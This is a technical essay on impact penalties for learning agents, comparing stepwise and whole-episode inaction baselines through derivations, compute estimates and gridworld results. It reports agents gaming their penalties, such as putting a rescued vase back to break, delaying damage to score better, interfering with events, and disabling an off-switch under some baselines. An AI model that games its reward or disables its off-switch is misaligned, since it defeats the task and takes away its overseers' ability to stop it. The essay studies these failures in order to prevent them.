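Suppose the reward at each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other steps. Over 200 steps, the total varies with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{200}$, or about 7. To detect a 2-point difference at two standard errors, the designer would need about 100 episodes where the vase breaks and 100 where it survives. If the designer could look only at the reward for the step where the vase breaks or survives, one episode of each kind would be enough. In a generation of 100 candidates, half of which break the vase, the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. The search can still learn, because the signal builds up over generations while the noise averages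 out, but it learns slowly.

An evolution strategy learns even more slowly when nearly all candidates behave alike. If every candidate breaks the vase, all the scores fall by the same 2 points and the penalty doesn't affect the direction of the update. The strategy can't learn to avoid breaking the vase until a perturbation produces a candidate that leaves it intact. This problem is most likely when the harm depends on one unusual action in one unusual situation. A robot that habitually drives too close to things is easier to correct, because one change to the clearance parameter affects every object it passes.

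Running every candidate from the same starting state with the same random events removes some of the luck from their scores, but the benefit fades once their episodes diverge. Ba and colleagues found no advantage in mirrored pairs for reasoning tasks, where a different early word can change everything after it.

Tan and colleagues' phone experiments show how much the missing information can matter. Their agent operates real Android apps for up to 30 steps, and a program checks at the end whether it completed the task. One wrong action often decides the outcome. For instance, when asked to reply to a particular post, the agent tends to search for its text, which the app can't find, and then scrolls until it runs out of steps. The researchers trained the agent on each of five tasks, either with the plain episode reward or with a score that credits individual actions. The figures are success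 rates in per cent.

| Task | Before training | Episode reward | Step-wise credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a post | 23.4 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| Set an alarm for an event | 9.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| Text a contact for a ride | 6.2 | 14.1 | 98.4 |
| Follow an account | 23.4 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Post a poll | 9.4 | 20.3 | 68.8 |

The plain reward worked nearly as well on some tasks but hardly at all on the ride request, and it is hard to predict how large the loss will be on a given task.

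The step-wise score is also a single number per candidate. Tan and colleagues compute it by grouping the steps from all candidates that show nearly the same screen. They compare the average result after each action with the average for that screen, then add up these differences over each candidate's steps. A candidate that takes the better action gets credit even if its episode fails for some other reason. This needs no additional episodes because it uses existing records. A designer could do the same with impact penalties by pooling what happened each time a candidate stood in front of the vase. The method requires different candidates to keep reaching nearly the same state, which is common on phone screens and in gridworlds but much rarer for a robot in an office.

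### What the comparisons cost to simulate

The stronger practical objection to step penalties is that they require a lot of simulation. For a generation of 100 candidates, each running for 200 steps, the task itself takes 20,000 simulated steps. A stepwise baseline without any look-ahead adds one simulated noop per step, which roughly doubles the total.

Catching delayed effects requires inaction rollouts, which take far more computation. If each rollout lasts 20 steps, running one from the actual state and one from the baseline state adds 40 simulated steps to every step of the task, or $20{,}000 \times 40 = 800{,}000$ additional steps per generation.

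The designer can save about half of this computation by using each rollout twice. After each action, one rollout simulates what would happen if the robot now stopped. At the next step, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had stopped one step earlier, and that rollout has already passed through it. The same rollout can therefore serve first for the actual state and then for the following baseline, if it runs one noop longer. In a world with chance events, the two uses share the same random outcomes, which may or may not suit the designer.

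A whole-episode inaction baseline requires one run of 200 noops, which all candidates with the same starting state can share. If each of the 100 candidates had a different starting state, the inaction runs would take 20,000 steps, as many as running the candidates on the task.

| Comparison | Extra simulated steps per generation |
|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 20,000 |
| Stepwise, two 20-step rollouts per step | about 800,000 |
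| Stepwise, each rollout used twice | about 400,000 |
| Whole-episode, one shared start, no rollouts | 200 |
| Whole-episode, one shared start, a 20-step rollout from every actual state | about 400,000 |

The last row shows that the large saving in computation comes from looking ahead less often. Switching to the whole-episode baseline while still looking 20 steps ahead from every state takes almost as much computation as reusing the stepwise rollouts.

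The overhead per step would be the same for a reinforcement learner, but an evolution strategy that needs several times as many steps to learn has several times the total overhead. Zheng and colleagues say more generally that their method becomes less attractive when running the environment takes more resources than running the model. Rollouts can run in parallel, though, and late results do little harm. When Hoy and colleagues let their evolution strategy continue without waiting for slow episodes, almost a fifth of the scores it used were one update out of date, but its success rate fell only from 72.7 to 71.9 per cent.

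These figures cover only simulation. Attainable utility also requires estimating what the agent could achieve from each state under each auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues used thirty auxiliary rewards by default. With that many rewards and a penalty that averages over whole rollouts, 800,000 rollout states require 24 million value estimates per generation.

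## When step penalties add up to a single comparison

When an evolution strategy receives the sum of 200 step comparisons, much of their detail may already have cancelled out. Each stepwise baseline branches off from the state the agent reached one step earlier, so neighbouring comparisons share a term with opposite signs. If the designer keeps the plus and minus signs, the 200 comparisons add up to a single comparison between the end of the episode and the end of an imagined episode in which the agent did nothing. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues derive this, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

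### Adding up signed differences

Assume for now that nothing happens by chance and that there is one auxiliary value, $V(s)$. Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ after a noop, and $I^k(s)$ the state after $k$ noops in a row. The episode runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$. If the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and does nothing from then on, the auxiliary value at the end is

$$W_t(s) = V\big(I^{T-t}(s)\big).$$

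At step $t$ the agent is in $s_t$, and the stepwise baseline state is $I(s_{t-1})$. An inaction rollout from each gives $W_t(s_t)$ and $W_t(I(s_{t-1}))$. But taking one noop from $s_{t-1}$ and then doing nothing until the end is the same as doing nothing from $s_{t-1}$ onwards, so the second value equals $W_{t-1}(s_{t-1})$. The signed difference that the action made is therefore

$$D_t = W_t(s_t) - W_{t-1}(s_{t-1}).$$

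In the sum over the episode, each $W_t(s_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t = W_T(s_T) - W_0(s_0) = V(s_T) - V\big(I^T(s_0)\big).$$

Suppose a room contains a 10-centimetre candle that burns down by 1 centimetre per step, and the auxiliary value is its length. After four steps of inaction, 6 centimetres would be left. The robot snaps off 3 centimetres at step 2 and sticks 2 of them back on at step 4, so the candle ends at 5. The signed differences for the four steps are 0, −3, 0 and +2, which add up to −1, or 5 minus 6. The burning doesn't affect the total because it happens in both the actual and the imagined episode.

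A designer who wanted only this signed total could replace the step-by-step rollouts, which used most of the simulation compute, with a single episode of noops. The formula omits effects that appear after step $T$, but the designer can compare at a later step $H$ by continuing both episodes with noops. The same cancellation then leaves $V(I^{H-T}(s_T)) - V(I^H(s_0))$.

### The discounted version

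In this notation, the rollout value of Krakovna and colleagues is

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V\big(I^k(s)\big),$$

and separating the first term from the rest gives

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s)).$$

The signed difference at step $t$ is now $RV(s_t) - RV(I(s_{t-1}))$. Multiply it by $\gamma^t$ and use the second equation to replace $\gamma RV(I(s_{t-1}))$ with $RV(s_{t-1}) - (1-\gamma)V(s_{t-1})$. Adding up over the episode, the rollout values cancel in pairs as before, and the total is

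$$\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t V(s_t) + \gamma^T RV(s_T)\right] - RV(s_0).$$

The bracket is the discounted average of the auxiliary value along the path the agent took, continued by noops after the episode ends. $RV(s_0)$ is the same average along the path of inaction. (A designer who gives the first step a weight of 1 instead of $\gamma$ divides everything by $\gamma$.)

Unlike in the undiscounted total, temporary changes don't fully cancel in the discounted total. Suppose the value drops by 3 at the first step and later recovers. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is about −0.06 if the loss lasts two steps and about −1.9 if it lasts a hundred.

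The derivation depends on the definition of $RV$ as a sum. For deterministic environments, Krakovna and colleagues give a recursive formula, $RV(s) = (1-\gamma)(V(s) + \gamma RV(I(s)))$, that does not match this definition. It applies an extra factor of $1-\gamma$ at every step of the rollout, so later states count for almost nothing. If $V$ is always 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the definition gives 1 and the recursion gives about 0.01. If the vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, the penalty should be 98 per cent of the penalty for smashing it immediately, but the recursion reduces it to about a hundredth of one per cent. This may be a slip in the write-up, but anyone who copies the formula into a fitness function will get a penalty that nearly ignores delayed effects.

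### Where the signs disappear

The signed total can't serve as an impact penalty. The inaction term is the same for every candidate with the same starting state, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The remaining term rewards the agent for ending with a high auxiliary value, however it gets there. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes nearly the same reward. Its basic method rewards the agent for its ability to complete possible later tasks, with a weight of $1-\gamma$ at each ordinary state and 1 at the final one. The discounted total of those rewards equals the bracket above if the world doesn't change after the episode. In a gridworld with a moving sushi dish, agents trained this way interfered to keep later tasks achievable.

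The function $f$ prevents this by removing the signs, either by taking absolute values or by counting only decreases. A stepwise penalty applies $f$ to each $D_t$ and then sums the results, while an end-of-episode score sums the signed differences and then applies $f$ once. If both use the same auxiliary value and rollout horizon, and there are no chance events, they differ only in this order.

Take a static room in which an agent's attainable value goes 10, 7, 7, 10. The net change is 0. The summed absolute change is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6, and the summed decrease is 3. The summed penalty can never be the smaller one. Let $L$ be the total of all losses over the episode and $G$ the total of all gains:

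| | Summed step by step | Taken once at the end | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | $L + G$ | $\lvert L - G\rvert$ | $2\min(L,G)$ |
| Decreases only | $L$ | $\max(L-G,\,0)$ | $\min(L,G)$ |

The quantity $\min(L,G)$ is the amount of change that the agent made and later reversed, in either order. The excess is the penalty for this reversed change, and the absolute version penalizes it twice because it counts both the change and the reversal. Therefore, a scheme that penalizes each loss and cancels the penalty on reversal adds up to a single comparison at the end of the episode.

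Turner and colleagues describe their penalty as a distance in a space with one dimension per auxiliary function. The summed penalty is then the length of the agent's path through this space, and the end-of-episode score is the distance between the point where the agent finished and the point it would have reached by doing nothing.

When nobody can repair the damage, the path never returns to an earlier state, so the step penalties add up to the penalty from a single comparison of the start and end states. In the two-vase world, for example, breaking vase 1 has a relative reachability penalty of $1/2$. Breaking vase 2 afterwards puts one more of the four states out of reach, which adds a penalty of $1/4$. The sum is $3/4$, the same as the penalty from comparing two whole vases directly with two broken ones.

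This holds more widely for relative reachability without discounting. In a static, deterministic world, an agent that moves from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ can't gain access to any new state, because it could already have reached that state by way of $s_t$. Every $D_t$ is then zero or negative, so $G$ and the excess are zero for any behaviour, and the stepwise comparisons only add computing time.

With discounting, the excess can come mostly from harmless movement. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 point for arriving at a charging dock, and $\gamma_r = 0.99$. A robot that walks 50 steps away from the dock lowers the goal's attainable value from 1 to about 0.61, and walking back restores it. The summed absolute penalty for the trip is 0.79, compared with 1 for destroying the dock, while the end-of-episode score for the trip is 0. Raising the discount factor to 0.996 reduces the summed penalty to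 0.36. Turner and colleagues also found that low discount factors substantially penalized movement in their gridworlds. For an evolution strategy with long episodes, this would add noise to fitness in proportion to how much a candidate moves.

Whether to keep the penalty for reversal depends on what the agent reverses. The penalty discourages the robot from rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the conveyor belt to break, but it also discourages the robot from closing a door it had to open.

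### Potential-based reward shaping

The same cancellation is the basis of a well-known result about reward shaping, which means adding hints to a reward so that a reinforcement learner finds good behaviour sooner. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of how hints can backfire. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forwards and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle earns the most by repeating them forever and never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

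In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid the problem. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Moving away from the goal now costs as much as moving towards it earned, and riding in a circle gains nothing. The discounted sum of the hints is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to nothing and every policy receives the same constant, so the best policies stay the best.

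The undiscounted $D_t$ has this form, with $\gamma = 1$ and $W_t$ as the potential. The original theorem doesn't cover potentials that change with time, as $W_t$ does, but Devlin and Kudenko extended it to them in 2012. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this extension. The terms still cancel as long as each step evaluates the old state with the potential in force when the agent leaves it, and the new state with the potential in force when the agent arrives. An impact penalty needs the same pairing. If the designer relearns $V$ halfway through an episode and updates only one side of a comparison, the middle terms no longer cancel.

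The bicycle example also shows what $f$ does. A bonus for progress alone counts changes in only one direction, so the bicycle can gain reward by going back and forth. A penalty on decreases alone also counts changes in one direction, but with the opposite sign, so the robot incurs a penalty each time it goes back and forth.

The two uses of the formula require opposite treatment of the last state. Shaping is not supposed to change which policy is optimal, but in a finite episode the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where the agent finishes. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) calls this a bias, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that it can change the optimal policy, since the agent influences its own final state. The usual remedy, due to Grześ in 2017, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving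 the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this works because each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, and no transition follows the last one to subtract what it added.

The end term of an impact penalty is what measures the impact. Suppose inaction would leave the auxiliary value at 10. A careless candidate lowers it to 7, and a careful one leaves it at 10. With the end term, their signed totals are −3 and 0. If the designer sets the final value to zero, the careless candidate gets −3 and then −7, the careful one gets 0 and then −10, and both totals are −10. Because the totals are equal, an evolution strategy that subtracts the generation's mean from every score would remove the penalty altogether.

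For the same reason, ordinary shaping with a zero terminal potential is useless to an evolution strategy. In Laud and DeJong's account, as Bahrpeyma describes it, shaping helps by shortening the wait between a decision and an informative reward. But an evolution strategy receives only the total reward for each episode, and shaping adds the same amount to that total in every episode from a given starting state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also keeps the end term, because in a task that rewards only reaching a goal, a zero terminal potential gives every episode that misses the goal the same return.

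A designer can drop the end term by accident, as in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, where all auxiliary values fall to zero at the goal. Suppose these values add up to 20 at the start, and to 15 once the agent has pushed the crate into the corner. Without normalisation, the careful agent's single penalty of 20 equals the careless agent's total of 5 + 15. Turner and colleagues divide each penalty by the current value of Scale, which separates the two agents, because the careful one gets 20/20 = 1 and the careless one gets 5/20 + 15/15 = 1.25. This division doesn't help an end-of-episode score, so the designer has to compute the auxiliary values as if the agent could carry on from its last state, which is how *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* sets up its later tasks.

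### Chance, short rollouts and missing noops

With random events, $W_t(s)$ becomes an expected value, and the cancellation holds on average. This is a case of the performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which states that the difference in value between two policies equals the expected, discounted sum of advantages along the path of one of them. An advantage is how much more the agent gains by taking its chosen action once and then following the other policy than by following the other policy from the start. If the other policy is inaction, the advantages are the signed step differences. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted lemma by the same cancelling of neighbouring terms, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) does so for episodes of fixed length.

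Chance matters more once $f$ removes the signs. Suppose a gust of wind leaves the auxiliary value at 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the robot does nothing. Turner and colleagues compare expected values at each step, so the robot's penalty is zero. If an end-of-episode score instead compares one actual run with one separate inaction run, the two values differ by 10 half the time, so the average penalty for doing nothing is 5. Averaging 25 runs on each side before taking the absolute value reduces this to about 1.1. Giving both runs the same gusts reduces it to zero, as long as the robot's actions don't change which random numbers the simulator uses for the wind.

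Rollouts that stop early leave a remainder. If each one looks exactly $h$ steps ahead, the signed differences add up to

$$V\big(I^h(s_T)\big) - V\big(I^h(s_0)\big) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[V\big(I^{h+1}(s_t)\big) - V\big(I^h(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The last sum collects what would have happened just beyond the horizon from each state the agent visited. Suppose a robot turns on a tap, the floor floods 30 steps later, and $h = 20$. When the robot turns on the tap, both rollouts end with a dry floor. Ten steps later the rollouts reach the flood, but by then the tap is running in the baseline too. The remainder cancels the flood exactly, so the robot is never penalised for it. Setting $h = 0$ gives the penalty without rollouts, which misses even a flood two steps away. In a static world the remainder is zero for every $h$, and rollouts are unnecessary.

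The remainder disappears if every rollout ends at the same time step in the episode, as in Turner and colleagues' work, rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. In the discounted version, a 20-step rollout at $\gamma = 0.99$ covers only 18 per cent of the total weight in $RV$. A designer can give the remaining weight to the last simulated state, which is exact if nothing would change after that.

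The designer can use several auxiliary functions without difficulty by applying $f$ to each one separately before adding the results. The cancellation and the formula for the excess then hold for each function. Adding first would let a gain of 3 for one goal offset a loss of 3 for another. With thirty functions, an end-of-episode score needs thirty values from the agent's final state and thirty from the inaction run.

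Normalisation stops the differences from cancelling, even when they keep their signs, because Scale changes from state to state. Suppose a single auxiliary value falls from 10 to 7 and then recovers to 10, and Scale equals the current value. The signed terms are −3/10 and +3/7, which add up to about 0.13 instead of 0. Dividing every difference by the starting state's Scale restores the cancellation and still removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards, but a loss then no longer weighs more when the agent has less left to lose.

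Finally, some agents have no noop. The derivation only requires that one fixed rule $I$ produce both the baseline step and the rest of the rollout, so $I$ doesn't have to mean doing nothing. The performance difference lemma likewise holds for any pair of policies. A baseline policy like the one in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* would therefore work, such as a simple lane-following controller for a car, but it must also choose the actions in the rollouts. If the controller chooses the baseline step and the rollout after it consists of noops, consecutive comparisons no longer share a term.

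### Charging for how long a change lasts

Papers that test the whole-episode inaction baseline usually do something different from a single comparison at the end. They compare the agent's state with the inaction path at every step and add up all the results:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f\Big(V\big(I^t(s_0)\big) - V(s_t)\Big).$$

This total penalizes a change again at every step while it lasts. The summed step penalty is like the length of the agent's path, the end-of-episode score is like the distance between two end points, and this running comparison is like the area between two curves. The table gives all three, using absolute changes, for a static room where the value would stay at 10 if the agent did nothing.

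| Auxiliary value over the episode | Summed step penalty | End-of-episode score | Running comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 7, 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 10, 10, 10, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10, 7, 10, 7 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The middle two rows describe the same damage, done early and done late. Only the running comparison distinguishes them, and the difference can grow very large over long episodes. If breaking a vase lowers the auxiliary value by 9 points, the running penalty over 200 steps is 1,701 for breaking it at step 12 and 99 for breaking it at step 190. A candidate can therefore improve its fitness by postponing the damage or, where the task allows, by ending the episode sooner. This repeated penalty for the same damage is one reason Turner and colleagues, and later *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, preferred the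 stepwise baseline.

Penalizing an effect by its duration makes sense if the harm grows with time, as when a robot blocks a fire exit. Discounting also gives this penalty a natural interpretation. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* treats $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the current task ends at any given step. A running comparison with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is then the expected result of a single comparison made when the task ends. Without $f$, it equals the discounted total of the stepwise differences, since both measure the average gap between the agent's path and the path of inaction.

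A designer can also estimate the running total from a single comparison. In the discussion below the post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) suggests drawing a random number $N$, running the agent's policy and the inaction policy for $N$ steps each, and comparing the two resulting states. If $N$ is equally likely to be any step from 1 to 200, the expected penalty is the running total divided by 200. The estimate is noisy, though, because a vase that breaks at step 190 shows up for only 11 of the 200 possible values of $N$.

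Krakovna and colleagues used the running comparison in their experiments with the whole-episode baseline, and so did Turner and colleagues when they swapped that baseline into their own method. Their agents received a new penalty at every step until they undid what they had done. An agent scored at the end of the episode receives one penalty and can avoid it by undoing what it did at the last moment, so those results don't directly show how it would behave.

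## Undoing one's own changes: where the two baselines disagree

If two penalties use the same auxiliary values and look equally far ahead, summing the penalty at each step and comparing with the baseline once at the end give different totals only when the agent makes a change and later reverses it. Some reversals are useful and others defeat the task, but neither inaction baseline distinguishes between them. The designer will therefore need another way to handle the cases the chosen baseline gets wrong.

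### The belt and the door

In the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The robot earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone. A robot that offsets collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks as it would have without the robot.

The door example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A robot must open the front door of a house to walk to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Closing the door prevents this but takes an extra step.

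Suppose the auxiliary value is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, and every comparison uses a forecast that extends far enough to show whether the vase breaks. On the belt, the forecast starts at 0, rises to 1 when the robot takes the vase off, and falls back to 0 if the robot returns it. At the door, the forecast starts at 1, falls to 0 when the door opens, and returns to 1 if the robot closes it. The stepwise total adds up these changes, while the whole-episode score compares the last forecast with the first.

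| Behaviour | Stepwise, absolute | Stepwise, decreases only | Whole-episode, absolute | Whole-episode, decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes vase off belt, leaves it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes vase off belt, puts it back | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens door, leaves it open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens door, closes it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, undoing never lowers the total penalty. The robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door either adds another 1 or changes nothing. Under the whole-episode baseline with absolute changes, undoing lowers the penalty from 1 to 0 in both cases, including the one where the designer wants the vase to stay off the belt. Counting only decreases removes the incentive to put the vase back, because the rescue was a pure improvement and incurred no penalty, but the robot still gains by closing the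 door.

Under the stepwise baseline, a larger $\beta$ doesn't make the robot close the door. Suppose the shopping trip earns 10 points and closing the door takes half a point of effort. If the penalty counts only decreases, the robot scores $10 - \beta$ if it leaves the door open and $9.5 - \beta$ if it closes it. Leaving the door open is always better than closing it, and once $\beta$ exceeds 10 the robot does better by staying at home. Under the whole-episode baseline, the robot scores $10 - \beta$ if it leaves the door open and 9.5 if it closes it, so it closes the door whenever $\beta$ is above 0.5.

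The same arithmetic applies to the belt if the robot earns 10 points for rescuing the vase and loses half a point for putting it back. With absolute changes and the whole-episode baseline, the robot puts the vase back whenever $\beta$ is above 0.5. No value of $\beta$ then produces both closed doors and rescued vases.

### The red light

In the 2020 post on baselines, Victoria Krakovna gave an example with higher stakes. A car must drive along a straight road from A to B. Once it accelerates, it keeps its speed, so a noop carries it forwards. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The car should stop, wait and accelerate again.

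Let the auxiliary value be 1 while the pedestrian is unharmed. While the car is parked, the forecast is 1. It drops to 0 when the car accelerates, because a car that accelerates and then does nothing will hit the pedestrian. The stepwise penalty immediately rises to 1. If the car then coasts through the light, its behaviour matches the noop, so the penalty stays at 1. If it brakes, the forecast returns to 1, and the total penalty becomes 2 if absolute changes count or stays at 1 if only decreases count. If only decreases count, coasting and braking therefore have equal penalties, and coasting scores better overall because the task reward is higher when the car doesn't wait. The whole-episode score is 1 for the collision and 0 for braking.

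This advantage depends on the car being parked when the episode starts. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction from the initial state can be unsafe too, for instance when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. Both baselines then include the collision, so coasting into the pedestrian has no penalty, and braking has a penalty of 1 if the designer penalizes absolute changes. A designer who relies on the whole-episode baseline should therefore start episodes in states where doing nothing is safe.

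### Results from the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared the starting-state, whole-episode and stepwise baselines with several deviation measures. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each pair of state and action. They reduced the share of random actions steadily from 100 per cent to zero over 9,000 episodes, then ran another 1,000 with no random actions. They averaged performance over 20 random seeds, on the scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

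The experiments tested the two reachability measures both with a discount factor of 0.99 and without discounting. They tested attainable utility only with discounting, because the undiscounted version had trouble converging. Relative reachability and attainable utility each had an absolute and a decrease-only version.

In the Sushi environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, which it can do equally fast with or without taking a dish from the conveyor belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route. Every penalty with an inaction baseline scored close to 1. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent take the sushi, and it scored 0. Unreachability passed with the starting-state baseline only because the agent couldn't restore the exact starting state, so the penalty stayed at its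 maximum whatever the agent did. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

The Vase environment gives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Episodes last 20 steps, and moving loses no points. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and all penalties did well with the starting-state or stepwise baseline. The failures occurred with the whole-episode baseline, and the next table gives its results in all four environments, including the Box environment and the off-switch test described earlier.

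| Deviation measure, whole-episode baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decreases only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
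| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decreases only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The absolute versions failed on Vase because the rescue is a change, and undoing it removes the penalty. More surprisingly, discounted relative reachability also failed when it counted only decreases, because the rescue makes states with a broken vase slightly harder to reach. In the baseline, the vase is already broken, whereas an agent that has rescued it would need several steps to break it. If breaking it takes five steps, the reachability of those states falls from 1 to $0.99^5$, or about 0.95.

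That loss is small, but the agent has no other reward to earn after the rescue and moving doesn't reduce its reward, so it does better by putting the vase back at any positive $\beta$. A single comparison at the end of the episode would create the same incentive, although the agent would avoid only one penalty instead of one for every remaining step. Without discounting, the delay doesn't matter, so the rescue has no penalty and the agent leaves the vase alone. The decreases-only version of attainable utility gave mixed results, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to convergence problems.

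No measure passed all four tests with the whole-episode baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability, counting only decreases, was the only measure to pass Sushi, Vase and Box, but it failed the off-switch test. It would be a reasonable starting point for a robot that can't reach its own off-switch.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the off-switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The stepwise baseline has no results in this environment because the rollout code assumed a deterministic world. The difference between penalizing absolute changes and penalizing decreases also depends on how the simulation handles interruption. Krakovna and colleagues note that the difference disappears in a related environment where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

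### Changing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues tested the baseline separately from the other parts of attainable utility preservation. They ran variants of their method in five gridworlds, with a reward of 1 for the task and a hidden performance penalty of 2 for the side effect. All the agents except the standard agent and the one without a model planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The full method uses the stepwise baseline and absolute changes, and the three variants below it in the table each alter one thing.

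| Agent | Crate in corner | Bumping into a human | Off-switch | Vase put back | Blocked pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Whole-episode baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Full formula, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
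| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The pallet tests for interference. It is moving towards a person, and the agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop it. Switching to the whole-episode baseline changed only the result for the vase. Relative reachability failed two tests, but the version in this experiment used the whole-episode baseline and discounting, and penalised only decreases in reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised both increases and decreases.

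The two groups got different results for the off-switch under the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues' agents didn't disable it, which may be because the group had chosen the best $\beta$ for each environment.

Both groups tested a case in which undoing is harmful, but neither tested one in which it is useful. A penalty that discourages all undoing can therefore pass every test, which is how the stepwise baseline got its good record. Krakovna told AXRP that the offsetting test still pointed at an important concept, but that her view of it had changed since the original experiments. The stepwise baseline has remained popular. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes attainable utility preservation as encouraging reversible behaviour. This is true in that it discourages the agent from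 losing options, but an agent that reverses a change is penalized a second time.

### Interference and chance

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the auxiliary reward or penalty left, it could do better than by following the baseline policy. Neither inaction baseline creates this incentive in a deterministic world, because doing nothing has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

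Chance can bring back the incentive to interfere. In the paper's example, a person walks into the room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. If the designer compares each episode with the average outcome of inaction, the baseline value is 0.9. In the unlucky episodes, a robot that lets the vase fall ends with a value of 0 and a penalty of 0.9, while one that gets in the person's way ends with a value of 1 and a penalty of at most 0.1. The designer should instead compare each episode with an inaction run in which the person behaves the same way, so that letting the vase fall incurs no penalty.

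According to the paper, it was unclear how to do this outside a simulator. But a designer who trains an evolution strategy in simulation can give both runs the same random events, as in the earlier example with gusts of wind.

### The case for the whole-episode baseline

Vika argued in 2020 for going back to the whole-episode baseline, on the grounds that a designer can't be expected to list everything the robot should leave alone but can be expected to state the task. Keeping the vase off the belt is the task, so the task reward should protect the vase. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, and the task doesn't require the door to stay open. The penalty can therefore encourage all undoing, provided the task reward is strong enough to stop the robot from undoing the task itself, just as the reward for an omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

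How long the robot has to undo its changes also matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests that short-term undoing is often desirable and rarely very harmful. Reversing an old change is riskier, because people may have made plans around it. If a robot moves the shelves in a warehouse in January, putting them back within the hour is harmless, but putting them back in June could disrupt everyone who has learned the new layout. Naiff and Goel therefore consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited number of steps and the designer compares it with inaction over the same period. Training that scores whole episodes already works this way, with the episode's length as the limit.

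Vika's argument holds only if the task reward continues to depend on the result. In the Vase environment, the robot gets its 50 points when it picks up the vase and loses nothing by putting it back. Vika proposed rewarding every state in which the vase is intact or off the belt, so that the reward stops if the robot puts it back on the belt.

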